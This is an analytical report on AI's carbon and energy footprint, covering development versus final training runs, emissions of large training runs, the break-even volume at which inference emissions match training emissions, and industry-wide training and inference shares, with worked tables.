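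The final training runs of the 2025 OLMo models emitted 312 tonnes, two-thirds of the models' operational emissions, and development emitted about half as much as the final runs. Later papers often say the final runs made up only half of the emissions, probably because Morrison and colleagues describe development in their abstract as about 50% of *training*. Development used 41% of the total GPU-hours.

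The institute's next generation of models, Olmo 3, needed far more experimentation. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 4,251 tonnes for this family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development emitted 2,757 tonnes, generating practice data 675, the final runs 647 (15% of the total), and hardware manufacturing 172. The total is more than eight times the 493 tonnes reported for the earlier OLMo models, but it includes the power used by the servers around the GPUs, which the 2025 study left out. Adding the same allowance to the older figure raises it to about 840 tonnes, so the like-for-like increase is about fivefold.

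Development grew because training grew. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, is so large that the experiments before it took 68.5% of that stage's GPU-hours. Experiments took more than 91% of the GPU-hours in each later stage, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single final fine-tuning run uses little compute, but the team tried many versions to find one that worked.

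Some of the new emissions come from running models rather than adjusting their parameters. Generating practice data, which models write for other models to learn from, emitted 675 tonnes, more than all the final runs. (This figure is rough because it applies the grid and overhead of the institute's Texas data centre to Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee.) Reinforcement learning also requires running the model, which must write many attempted answers for software to score. The larger Olmo 3 has a reasoning version and a standard one. The stages specific to the reasoning version used 98 MWh, 17 times as much as those specific to the standard version. Writing attempted answers, which averaged over 10,000 tokens, took 87% of the 98 MWh. The reasoning stages still emitted only 33 tonnes, against 503 for the base model that both versions share.

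*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations, built by the French laboratory Kyutai. The whole project used about 5,000 MWh and emitted 319 tonnes, hardware included. It used nearly four times as much electricity as GPT-3's final run but emitted less carbon because the computers were in Paris. The final runs took less than 4% of the computing, the lowest share on record. Designing and tuning the model took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and safety analyses and ablation studies 11%. Ablation studies remove or change one part of a model at a time to see whether it matters.

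Moshi is a poor guide to text models, though, because it was a new kind of system. Its speech component needed a lot of exploration, and the final pretraining run used 3.9% of the computing spent on pretraining. Kyutai also trained a conventional text model as Moshi's starting point, and that model's final run used 15.5%. Olmo 3's final runs used 18% of GPU-hours, excluding data generation. The last two figures are close, and both are for recent text models of a familiar design.

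Commercial developers don't publish logs like these, but some of their spending is public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for the research group Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used Epoch AI's earlier estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

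| Project or company | Share of final runs | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 2025 | 66% | Operational emissions |
| BLOOM | 37% | Emissions from GPU electricity |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | GPU-hours, without data generation |
| Moshi | Under 4% | GPU-hours |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | Research computing spending |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | Research computing spending |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Research computing spending |

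The company figures have wide margins of error. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from the number of calculations it needed, using assumed rental prices and efficiency for the chips. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% excluding its video generator, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train.

These percentages are also shares of spending, not energy. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is working or idle between experiments, but it draws less power when idle, so final runs probably take a somewhat larger share of energy than of spending. The effect was slight at the Allen Institute, where development took 82.2% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours and 80.9% of its GPU energy. A more serious problem is that a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models it hasn't released yet. Multiplying the emissions of one model's final run by ten, based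 on OpenAI's 9.6%, would attribute emissions from that other work to the model.

A smaller multiplier is easier to defend. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 Amazon paper by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, puts the ratio of a whole project to its final run at two to three for familiar designs and up to 25 for new ones. Olmo 3 has a familiar design, but its ratio is 5.6 by GPU-hours. For a text model trained today with several rounds of fine-tuning, five or six is probably more accurate than two.

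### The largest recent runs

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that better models, chips, data centres and locations could cut the energy used in training by a factor of up to 100 and the emissions by a factor of up to 1,000. They predicted that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted these practices. That forecast is hard to test directly because nobody has measured the field's total, but the largest individual training runs have grown much larger since then.

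| Model | Training emissions | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 552 t | Estimate, using OpenAI's measurements |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 15,000 t | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 420 t | Disclosed by Meta |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 20,400 t, including 18 months of use | Disclosed by Mistral AI |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (2025) | 1,999 t | Disclosed by Meta |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 647 t for the final runs, 4,251 t in all | Disclosed by the Allen Institute |
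| Grok 4 (2025) | 72,816 t or 154,000 t | Two outside estimates |

Even small models now take much more training than they used to. Meta reported training emissions of 31 tonnes for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 420 tonnes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It had increased the training text from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, because a small model trained for longer can do work that would otherwise need a larger one. Developers who do this accept higher emissions in training to reduce emissions each time the model is used.

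Meta's figure of 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4 comes from the model card, a document published with the model, which NVIDIA's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page reproduces. That figure is location-based. Meta also reports a market-based total of zero, since it buys enough clean power to match its electricity use. According to the copy on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, Meta multiplied 7.38 million GPU-hours by the chip's peak power of 700 W and adjusted for PUE. Peak power slightly overstates what the GPUs draw, but the calculation leaves out the rest of the server. At the Allen Institute, GPUs of the same type drew roughly 600 W during training, and the other equipment added 74%. With those numbers, training Llama 4 would have emitted about 3,000 tonnes, not counting development.

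The largest figure disclosed by a developer is Mistral AI's 20,400 tonnes, but it combines training and usage. As Willison quotes it, the figure is the footprint of training Mistral Large 2 "after 18 months of usage", so it can't be compared with Llama 4's.

When developers disclose nothing about a model, outsiders estimate its training energy from the likely number of calculations and guess where it was trained. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses this method to estimate about 15,000 tonnes for GPT-4, close to an earlier estimate of 12,000 to 15,000. The same method overestimated BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, compared with a true figure of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. Most of its other estimates were close to published values, but an estimate can be off by a factor of three or four whenever the location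 is a guess.

Elon Musk's company xAI is known to have trained Grok 4 at a data centre in Memphis that relies on natural gas. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about 240 times as much as GPT-3, and emitted 154,000 tonnes at 490 g per kWh. At the 640 g per kWh that the Sustainable AI Group uses for on-site gas, emissions would have been nearly 200,000 tonnes. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives 72,816 tonnes, less than half of Epoch AI's figure, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. For 310 gigawatt-hours to produce so little, the electricity would have to emit only 235 g per kWh, which no ordinary gas plant achieves. The two estimates therefore probably assume different amounts of electricity, and only xAI could confirm how much it used.

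## How much use does it take for inference to emit as much as training?

A model's break-even volume is the number of queries at which its inference emissions equal its training emissions. Published figures range from about 200 million queries, for a very small model on a mostly idle server, to 276 billion, for a small model that Meta trained for an unusually long time. Whether a model reaches its break-even volume depends on how many people use it, what they ask it to do and how soon its developer replaces it.

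### The formula

Let T stand for the emissions from training, c for the average emissions of one query and N for the number of queries so far. Inference has then emitted N·c, which equals training when N·c = T. The break-even volume, N*, is therefore:

N* = T ÷ c

Training's share of the model's emissions to date, f, is:

f = T ÷ (T + N·c)

Dividing top and bottom by T gives f = 1 ÷ (1 + N/N*), so training's share depends only on the ratio of use to the break-even volume. Training makes up half of the total at break-even, a quarter at three times that volume and a tenth at nine times. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) expresses the same threshold as a time, the "inference crossover point", when cumulative inference energy equals training energy. If use is steady, the number of days to reach that point is N* divided by the number of queries a day.

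The formula works for energy as well as carbon, but T and c must cover the same equipment. If T includes the whole data centre and c only the GPUs, the break-even volume can come out nearly twice as high as it should.

### A worked example in energy

Suppose training takes 45,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), the figure Bashir and colleagues at Amazon use for a frontier model, and a query takes 0.34 Wh, Altman's average for ChatGPT. Inference would then use as much energy as training after about 132 billion queries (45 billion Wh divided by 0.34 Wh per query).

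ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. At that rate, the model's inference would emit as much as its training in 53 days. At 10 million queries a day it would take about 36 years, longer than any developer keeps a model in service.

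Both inputs are uncertain. The 45,000 MWh covers only the final training run, and final runs took less than a fifth of the computing that Morrison and colleagues counted for Olmo 3. The largest final runs also now use well over 45,000 MWh. The 0.34 Wh is for a short chat. *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 2.8 Wh for a standard request to GPT-5.2. Oviedo and colleagues simulated long reasoning answers and got 3.91 Wh, and Bahi's figure for a coding agent's task, from one user's logs, is 150 Wh.

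| Assumption changed | Break-even volume | Time at 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 132 billion | 36 years |
| Training energy five times as high, to include development | 662 billion | 181 years |
| Training at 310,000 MWh, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 912 billion | 250 years |
| 2.8 Wh per query | 16 billion | 4.4 years |
| 3.91 Wh per query | 11.5 billion | 3.2 years |
| 150 Wh per task | 300 million | 30 days |

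The amount of use needed depends as much on the type of work as on the size of the training run. Inference for a service that handles 10 million short chats a day never emits as much as a frontier training run, but at 10 million coding tasks a day it does so in a month. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, inference would match the emissions of even a training run the size of Grok 4's in a year.

### The same example in carbon

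If a developer trains and serves the model on the same grid, the carbon intensity cancels out and the break-even volume stays at 132 billion queries. If the grids differ, the break-even volume scales with the ratio of the training grid's intensity to the serving grid's. The table uses the intensities from the comparison of BLOOM and GPT-3, 57 g per kWh for France and 429 g per kWh for the US average.

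| Training grid | Serving grid | Training emissions | Emissions per query | Break-even volume | Time at 2.5 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 429 g | 429 g | 19,305 t | 0.146 g | 132 billion | 53 days |
| 57 g | 429 g | 2,565 t | 0.146 g | 17.6 billion | 7 days |
| 429 g | 57 g | 19,305 t | 0.019 g | 996 billion | 398 days |

Energy use is the same in every row of the table, but the break-even volume varies 57-fold. At 10 million queries a day, the model trained on the clean grid and served on the dirty one breaks even in under five years instead of 36. Including emissions from hardware manufacturing, which the table leaves out, would narrow the range somewhat because they don't depend on where the chips run.

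A low break-even volume can result from low training emissions, as in the second row, or from wasteful serving, so it isn't necessarily good or bad. Anything that makes inference more efficient, including compression, raises the break-even volume.

Mistral AI's published figures, as Willison quotes them, allow a rough estimate for a commercial model. Mistral Large 2's total of 20,400 tonnes covers training and 18 months of use. If training had caused all of it, emissions from use would equal those from training after 17.9 billion answers at 1.14 g each, or about 33 million a day over the 18 months. The true threshold is lower because some of the total came from use.

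### Break-even counts from measurements

In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) used CodeCarbon to measure the energy used by 88 models on ten tasks, from classifying film reviews to generating images. They ran the models on an Amazon server in Oregon with eight A100 GPUs. Each model processed 1,000 inputs from each dataset, one at a time, and they repeated every run ten times.

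They could calculate break-even volumes for only four of the models, the BLOOMz family, which are versions of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions. They took the training energy from the BLOOM project's logs and estimated the fine-tuning energy from the BLOOMz team's logs and the GPUs' rated power.

| Model | Training and fine-tuning | Energy per inference | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
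| BLOOMz-560M | 11,048 kWh | 0.054 Wh | 205 million |
| BLOOMz-1B | 18,133 kWh | 0.062 Wh | 292 million |
| BLOOMz-3B | 28,876 kWh | 0.073 Wh | 396 million |
| BLOOMz-7B | 59,257 kWh | 0.10 Wh | 593 million |

These volumes are low for a commercial service, mainly because each inference used a lot of energy under the test conditions. The models processed one request at a time on a single GPU, but the energy readings included the idle power of the other seven GPUs. That probably explains why the largest model used less than twice as much energy per inference as the smallest, although it has about twelve times as many parameters. The answers were very short, from one token for a classification to about twelve for a summary.

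At 10 million queries a day, inference for BLOOMz-7B would take 59 days to use as much energy as training did. Luccioni and colleagues concluded that inference for ChatGPT, which by one estimate had reached 10 million daily users, would use more energy than its training within weeks or months, even if each user sent one query a day. This is plausible, but it assumes that ChatGPT has the same ratio of training energy to energy per query as much smaller models on a poorly used server.

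Morrison and colleagues tested the OLMo models under conditions closer to those of a commercial service. They ran each model on one H100 GPU with efficient serving software and sent it 2,400 prompts from a public collection of chats. The answers were about 190 to 230 tokens long. The prompts arrived at an average of one per second, at eight per second, or all at once to keep the GPU fully busy.

| Model | Tokens of training text | Break-even, one per second | Break-even, eight per second | Break-even, all at once |
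|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 1.05 billion | 7.68 billion | 20.9 billion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.6 trillion | 1.89 billion | 12.8 billion | 22.1 billion |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 trillion | 1.13 billion | 7.52 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 9.12 billion | 59.5 billion | 276 billion |

For OLMo 2 7B, the break-even volume is 20 times as high at the heaviest load as at the lightest, on the same chip and grid. If BLOOMz-7B had run as efficiently as OLMo 2 7B did on the fully busy GPU, its break-even volume would have been about 8 billion instead of 593 million.

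Morrison and colleagues measured only the GPU energy of active inference, leaving out idle time and the rest of the server, which overstates the break-even volumes for a real service. They also counted only final training runs, which understates the volumes if development is included.

### A rule of thumb for tokens

Researchers can estimate the threshold without measuring energy. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) uses rough arithmetic to estimate that deployment takes more computing than the main stage of training once the model has generated more tokens than it was trained on.

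Morrison and colleagues' measurements can be used to check the rule. For answers of about 210 tokens, it predicts a break-even volume of 19 billion answers for OLMo 2 7B, compared with 20.9 billion measured on a fully busy GPU. It predicts 27 billion for OLMo 2 13B (measured 22.1 billion) and 9.5 billion for Llama 2 13B (measured 13.3 billion), so all three predictions are within about 30%. For Llama 3.1 8B it predicts 71 billion, about a quarter of the measured 276 billion. Part of the gap arises because Llama 3.1 8B used less energy per answer than OLMo 2 7B, and because Meta calculated its training emissions as if the GPUs had drawn peak power throughout.

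The rule gives a reasonable first estimate for a well-run service if the developer trains and serves the model on grids with similar carbon intensity. It doesn't account for the experiments that preceded the final training run, or for lightly loaded servers, where inference emissions match those of training after much less use.

### The claim about GPT-4

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMCO2*, a paper about software that predicts inference emissions, state in their introduction that 121 days of serving GPT-4 emit as much carbon as training it did. The figure comes from a short calculation:

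1. GPT-4 learned from 13 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading one during inference. Training therefore equals reading 39 trillion tokens.
2. OpenAI handles 270 million requests a day with an average prompt of 1,200 tokens, which comes to 324 billion tokens a day.
3. Dividing 39 trillion by 324 billion gives about 120 days.

The 121-day estimate uses no measurements of energy or carbon. It assumes that training and inference use the same energy per calculation and run on equally clean electricity, although chips are usually busier during training, which lowers the energy per calculation. It also leaves out the tokens that GPT-4 writes, which take far more energy each than the ones it reads. The equal-energy assumption and the missing tokens both understate inference emissions, so the real break-even would come sooner.

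The request count, by contrast, makes the 121-day estimate too short, because the 270 million requests were for all of OpenAI, which was also serving GPT-3.5 Turbo. If GPT-4 had handled only a quarter of them, the same calculation would give about 480 days. The 121-day figure is therefore a useful order-of-magnitude estimate for a very popular model in 2023, but it isn't a finding about GPT-4.

According to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), Chien and colleagues modelled a language model that received as many requests as a search engine, and estimated that its inference would use 1,386 times the energy used to train GPT-3. Training would then be less than 0.1% of the total. The ratio is this high partly because GPT-3's training was small by current standards.

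### How the cost of one use falls

Fernandez and colleagues apply their three-part formula for the emissions of one use (inference, a share of the hardware and a share of training) to OLMo 2 7B, using Morrison and colleagues' training and serving data and assuming the GPUs last four years. Emissions per use fall steeply as the model is used more, then level off near those of inference alone. They found that emissions per use are extremely sensitive to the model's total use until it has answered at least tens of billions of requests.

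A simplified version of their case shows why. Training OLMo 2 7B emitted 52 tonnes, and each request emits 0.0025 g when the GPU is fully busy, or about 0.05 g when requests arrive once a second. The table adds training emissions to each figure, leaving out hardware and experiments.

| Lifetime requests | Training's share per request | Total per request, busy GPU | Total per request, lightly loaded GPU |
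|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.052 g | 0.055 g | 0.10 g |
| 10 billion | 0.0052 g | 0.0077 g | 0.055 g |
| 100 billion | 0.0005 g | 0.0030 g | 0.050 g |

After a billion requests, serving the model twenty times more efficiently only halves the emissions per request, because most of the remaining emissions come from training. After 100 billion, the same improvement cuts emissions per request by a factor of about 17. Making serving more efficient, by any method, therefore has a limited effect on a model's total footprint until people use it heavily.

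### Three choices that no standard settles

A company calculates an amortised figure by dividing a model's training emissions by its lifetime use. Bashir and colleagues argue that neither number has an agreed definition. Companies must choose a boundary, a unit of work and a lifetime.

BLOOM's training total ranges from 24.7 to 123.8 tonnes depending only on which emissions are counted as training. Developers also keep updating released models, and there is no standard for whether an update's emissions are counted separately or added to the original model's total. If every company that builds on Llama 3 reports all of the model's training emissions, they are counted thousands of times, but if each company leaves them to someone else, they may not be counted at all.

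Each customer's share of the training emissions depends on the unit of work the company counts. Counting requests is easy, but it gives a one-word classification the same share as a 4,000-token conversation, even though energy per request can differ sixfold within one model and more than 25-fold between types of task. Counting tokens is fairer for text but doesn't work for images or sound. The time a request occupies a chip tracks energy best, but many companies don't record it and it's hard to forecast. Bashir and colleagues recommend counting tokens for text models and also reporting chip time for comparisons.

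A model's lifetime has to be forecast, because its developer retires it when something better arrives, and nobody can know that date when training begins. Among the models listed, GPT-4 lasted about 25 months, GPT-3.5 Turbo 16, Llama 2 14 and Claude 2 13, counting from release until the developer retired the model or released its successor. Use is just as hard to predict. Traffic to ChatGPT rose 55% after the release of GPT-4o, and a lasting rise of that size would cut each request's share of training emissions by about a third.

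These choices multiply. A factor of 5 for the boundary, 6 to 25 for the unit and 2 for the lifetime gives a combined factor of 60 to 250, so two defensible reports on the same model can differ more than a hundredfold in the training emissions they assign to one request. The unit is the largest factor, but it matters much less for break-even because it changes how training emissions are divided among requests and leaves the model's total emissions from training and inference the same.

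Bashir and colleagues also calculated training's share of lifetime emissions for a model that took 45,000 MWh to train. Their narrow boundary covers the final training run, and their wide one adds research and development.

| Boundary | At 10 million requests a day | At 100 million | At 2.5 billion | At 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Wide | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

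They don't give the exact energy per request or lifetime behind these percentages, but I can reproduce all eight by assuming 0.34 Wh per request, a life of 26 months, and a training footprint five times as large when development is included. On those assumptions, the model needs about 170 million requests a day for inference to emit as much as training by the time it retires, or about 840 million with development included.

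Because a model's lifetime is uncertain, Bashir and colleagues propose that companies start with a cautious estimate, revise it every quarter or year as usage data arrive, and publish a final figure when they retire the model. If a company retires a model early, it would spread the remaining training emissions over the requests the model actually served, so that an optimistic forecast doesn't leave some emissions uncounted.

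### Open models

No such correction is possible for most open models. Anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, so the developer never learns how many requests they answer. People can also keep using their copies after a successor is released.

Download counts are a poor substitute for inference counts. By November 2023, people had downloaded BLOOMz-7B 606,096 times from Hugging Face. Each download would have had to lead to about 980 inferences on average for the model to reach its break-even volume of 593 million. But a download could lead to only a handful of inferences if someone tries the model once and deletes it, or to millions if a company uses it to run a busy website. Bashir and colleagues suggest estimating use from download counts, traffic samples and surveys, and expect these to give only the order of magnitude.

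### Which models reach break-even

The most heavily used commercial models emit more in inference than in training. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, inference uses as much energy as a 45,000 MWh training run in under two months, or in about nine months if development multiplies the training energy by five. Such models have lasted 13 to 25 months, longer than either period. But those messages go to a whole product, which can route them to several models. A model that receives a tenth of them would take about 17 months to use as much energy as its final training run, not counting development, and might be retired before then.

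Training emits more than inference for models with few users. These include nearly all research models, which Fernandez and colleagues note their creators don't deploy at scale, and most models that a company or government trains from scratch for its own use. At 10 million short requests a day, training a frontier model accounts for 94 to 99% of its emissions. Smaller models need less use for inference to emit as much as training, but at that rate even OLMo 2 7B would take almost six years on a fully busy GPU.

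The largest recent models fall in between. To match a 310,000 MWh training run like Grok 4's within 13 to 25 months, a model would have to answer 1.2 to 2.3 billion short queries a day. If every query needed a long reasoning answer that used 3.91 Wh, 100 to 200 million a day would be enough. Agents could lower the threshold much further, so a company with a modest number of users who run agents all day may emit more from inference than one with many users who ask short questions.

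## Does inference now use more energy than training across the AI industry?

Inference probably uses more than half of the electricity that goes into AI computing worldwide, but the evidence doesn't support the common claim that it uses 80 to 90%. At the companies that build the most capable models, research and training took more of the computing budget than inference in 2024 and 2025, the latest years for which a split is public. Nobody has measured the whole industry, so any industry-wide estimate has to rely on some old fleet figures and a few sets of company accounts.

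### Google and Meta before ChatGPT

The firmest measurement predates the chatbot boom. "The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" (Patterson et al., 2022) reported that inference took about 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning and training about 40%. The split was similar in each of the three weeks sampled, one each in April 2019, 2020 and 2021. The count covered research and testing as well as live services, so training's 40% included more than final training runs.

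*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) gave a higher share for Meta, which had allocated 70% of its AI infrastructure's power capacity to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. But capacity is the most power that equipment can draw, and a company sizes its inference servers for the busiest hour of the day, while training jobs run around the clock. Inference therefore probably used less than 70% of Meta's AI electricity.

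Much of the AI at both companies ranked search results, recommended posts and chose advertisements. These models were small by current standards and ran billions of times a day, which raises inference's share of the energy used. The two figures are still a fair guide to that kind of computing, which remains a large part of the industry, but they are little help in judging companies that mainly build language models.

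### Where "80 to 90%" comes from

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), a report from the United Nations University's institute for water and environment (UNU-INWEH), puts inference at 80 to 90% of AI's total energy use. Journalists now repeat the figure, as Hart did in November in *AI Inference Consumes 80-90% Energy, Driving Industry Collaboration* (2026). The report shows no calculation for it and credits only Jegham and colleagues, whose paper estimates the energy of single requests from response times. That method can't produce an industry-wide share because it doesn't measure how much training companies do.

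The range was circulating well before that paper. Patterson and colleagues' 2021 study of training emissions cites an Nvidia estimate that inference made up 80 to 90% of the machine-learning workload, and an Amazon claim that it made up 90% of machine-learning demand in the cloud. Both figures date from 2019, when both companies were selling chips for inference, and neither measures energy use.

UNU-INWEH's other numbers also make the share hard to accept. It puts the electricity use of all AI workloads in 2025 at about 93 terawatt-hours (TWh), so inference would have used 74 to 84 TWh. Its estimates for particular uses are far smaller:

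| Use | Assumption | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT text | 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.42 Wh | 0.38 TWh |
| Images | 300 million a day at 2.9 Wh | 0.32 TWh |
| Video | 25 million clips a day, a fifth of them at 415 Wh and the rest at 90 Wh | 1.4 TWh |
| AI answers for every web search | 5 trillion searches a year at 3 Wh | 15 TWh |

The first three rows add up to 2.1 TWh, less than 3% of the electricity attributed to inference. Including the last row, a hypothetical scenario, brings the total to about 17 TWh. The remaining 57 TWh or more could come from recommendation systems, business software and agents, but UNU-INWEH doesn't estimate these.

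### The IEA's "decisive" shift

The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, also says that the balance of AI's energy use has already "shifted decisively from training to inference". The claim appears in the takeaways of a chapter on efficiency, which gives no source for it and no breakdown of energy use between the two.

The agency's demand model can't separate training from inference either, because it works from server shipments, and the same chip can train a model one week and answer prompts the next. Other parts of the report explain why inference is growing quickly. Large model providers reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue in a year, and people increasingly use reasoning models and agents. But training has also grown quickly, so this growth doesn't establish which uses more energy. The statement is best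 read as an informed judgement, since the IEA's reviewers included people from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral AI, who may know their own companies' splits.

### What the model developers spend

Financial figures suggest the opposite. Epoch AI has estimated how several developers divide their spending on computing, using press reports for OpenAI and Anthropic and stock-exchange filings for MiniMax and Z.ai. "R&D" here covers research, experiments and training.

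| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference | Inference's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The OpenAI figures come from documents the company gave investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year. They list $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research computing, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. Assuming three years instead lowers inference's share to 23%, and counting only the $1 billion charge raises it to 31%, so inference stays below half in either case.

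Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference spending from a reported gross margin of 40%. On revenue of $4.5 billion, that leaves $2.7 billion as the cost of serving customers, and Epoch AI treats all of it as inference. Some of that money may have paid for other things, such as customer support, and the margin may leave out the cost of answering free users. The two Chinese companies' numbers are more reliable because they come from formal filings, but both companies were small and had little revenue compared with their research spending.

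All these figures omit inference that other companies pay for. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that such hosting would add roughly 25% to the computing of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives 50% as an upper bound for OpenAI. Adding 25% to the spending totals, all of it as inference, raises inference's share of spending to 41% for OpenAI in 2024 and from below half to 52% for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic's share could be lower if the $2.7 billion already includes some of the hosting.

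Only figures for total spending on computing are available for 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, while its revenue approached a rate of $45 billion a year by May, or about $11 billion a quarter.

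Those totals allow a rough test of whether Anthropic spends more on inference than on training. In 2025 it spent about 60 cents on inference for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference would have cost $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than the company's entire computing bill, so the cost per dollar must have fallen. Inference would be half the bill at about 27 cents per dollar. Unless Anthropic cut its inference cost per dollar of revenue by more than half within months, it was spending more on inference than on training by mid-2026. Cloud hosting weakens this conclusion somewhat, because some of Anthropic's revenue may come from requests that cloud companies run on their own servers at their own expense.

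### Why spending is only a proxy for energy

Electricity is a small part of what a developer pays for computing. For OpenAI's largest 2024 training run, Epoch AI assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour for each H100 GPU. Including its share of the server's and building's consumption, an H100 uses about 1.1 kWh per hour. At 10 cents per kWh, that costs 11 cents, or 4 to 7% of the rent. The rest pays for the chip, the data centre and the supplier's profit, all of which can change while electricity use stays the same. Epoch AI reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, so part of this year's increase in spending reflects higher prices.

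Idle time also distorts the comparison. Inference servers are underused when customers are asleep, so a dollar spent on them buys less electricity than a dollar spent on a long training run. Chip age has the opposite effect. Older chips are cheaper to rent but need more electricity for the same work, because the performance per watt of the best AI chips has improved by 30 to 40% a year, according to the IEA. If a developer trains on its newest chips and serves customers on older ones, inference uses more electricity per dollar than training.

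These distortions would have to be large to reverse the OpenAI result. Inference would have needed to use 2.8 times as much electricity per dollar as R&D for their total electricity use to be equal in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, a ratio of 1.5 would be enough, which is quite possible. OpenAI therefore almost certainly used more electricity for R&D than for its own inference in 2024, but it is unclear which used more at Anthropic in 2025.

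The split between training and inference can also change when it is measured in carbon instead of energy. Suppose a company uses equal amounts of electricity for training and inference, but trains at a site with its own gas plant (640 g per kWh) and runs inference on grids like Google's (345 g per kWh). Training would then cause 65% of its operational emissions.

### How the figures fit together

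The high shares from Google and Meta and the low ones from OpenAI and Anthropic cover different parts of the industry. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's working AI computing power each of the best-equipped model developers had at the end of 2025. Its unit is the H100 equivalent, the number of H100 GPUs with the same peak performance.

| Developer | Share of the world's AI computing power |
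|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 to 15% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | 20 to 30% |
| Cloud companies' hosting of OpenAI and Anthropic models | Up to about 5% |
| The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta | About 15% |

Together these come to 35 to 50%, and Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably had less than half. The estimate is tentative because it depends on how many of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by then were already running, and on how Google and Meta divide their chips internally. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's went to systems that recommend content and advertisements. The rest of the world's AI computing power runs smaller developers' language models, open models that anyone can download, image and audio generators, and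 recommendation systems.

A weighted average gives an estimate for the whole industry. Suppose the five developers have 45% of the computing power and use 40% of it for inference, as Anthropic did in 2025. If everyone else uses 60% for inference, as Google did before ChatGPT, inference uses 51% of the industry's computing power. If everyone else uses 70%, as Meta did, the figure is 57%. If the five developers have since moved to 60%, the range becomes 60 to 66%. These estimates assume that electricity use is proportional to computing power and that old fleet figures still hold, so they are only a rough indication that inference uses somewhat more energy than training.

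The same arithmetic rules out the 80 to 90% claim for 2025 more firmly. Even if every chip outside the five developers ran only inference, the five would have had to use at least 56% of their own computing for inference for the industry to reach 80%, and 78% for it to reach 90%. No published split from 2024 or 2025 comes near that.

### Inference inside training

Comparing inference with training is also difficult because developers now run finished models as part of training new ones. Morrison and colleagues found that generating practice data caused about a sixth of Olmo 3's operational emissions, and that most of the electricity for the reasoning version's reinforcement learning was used to generate attempted answers.

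Running a model during development uses the chip in the same way as answering a customer, but company accounts classify computing by its purpose and count this work as R&D. Classifying it by the type of computation would give a different split between training and inference for the same electricity use. If a sixth of Anthropic's R&D computing spending in 2025 went on running models, counting that $0.7 billion as inference would raise inference from 40% to 50% of the total. Anthropic doesn't publish the real fraction, which could be higher or lower.

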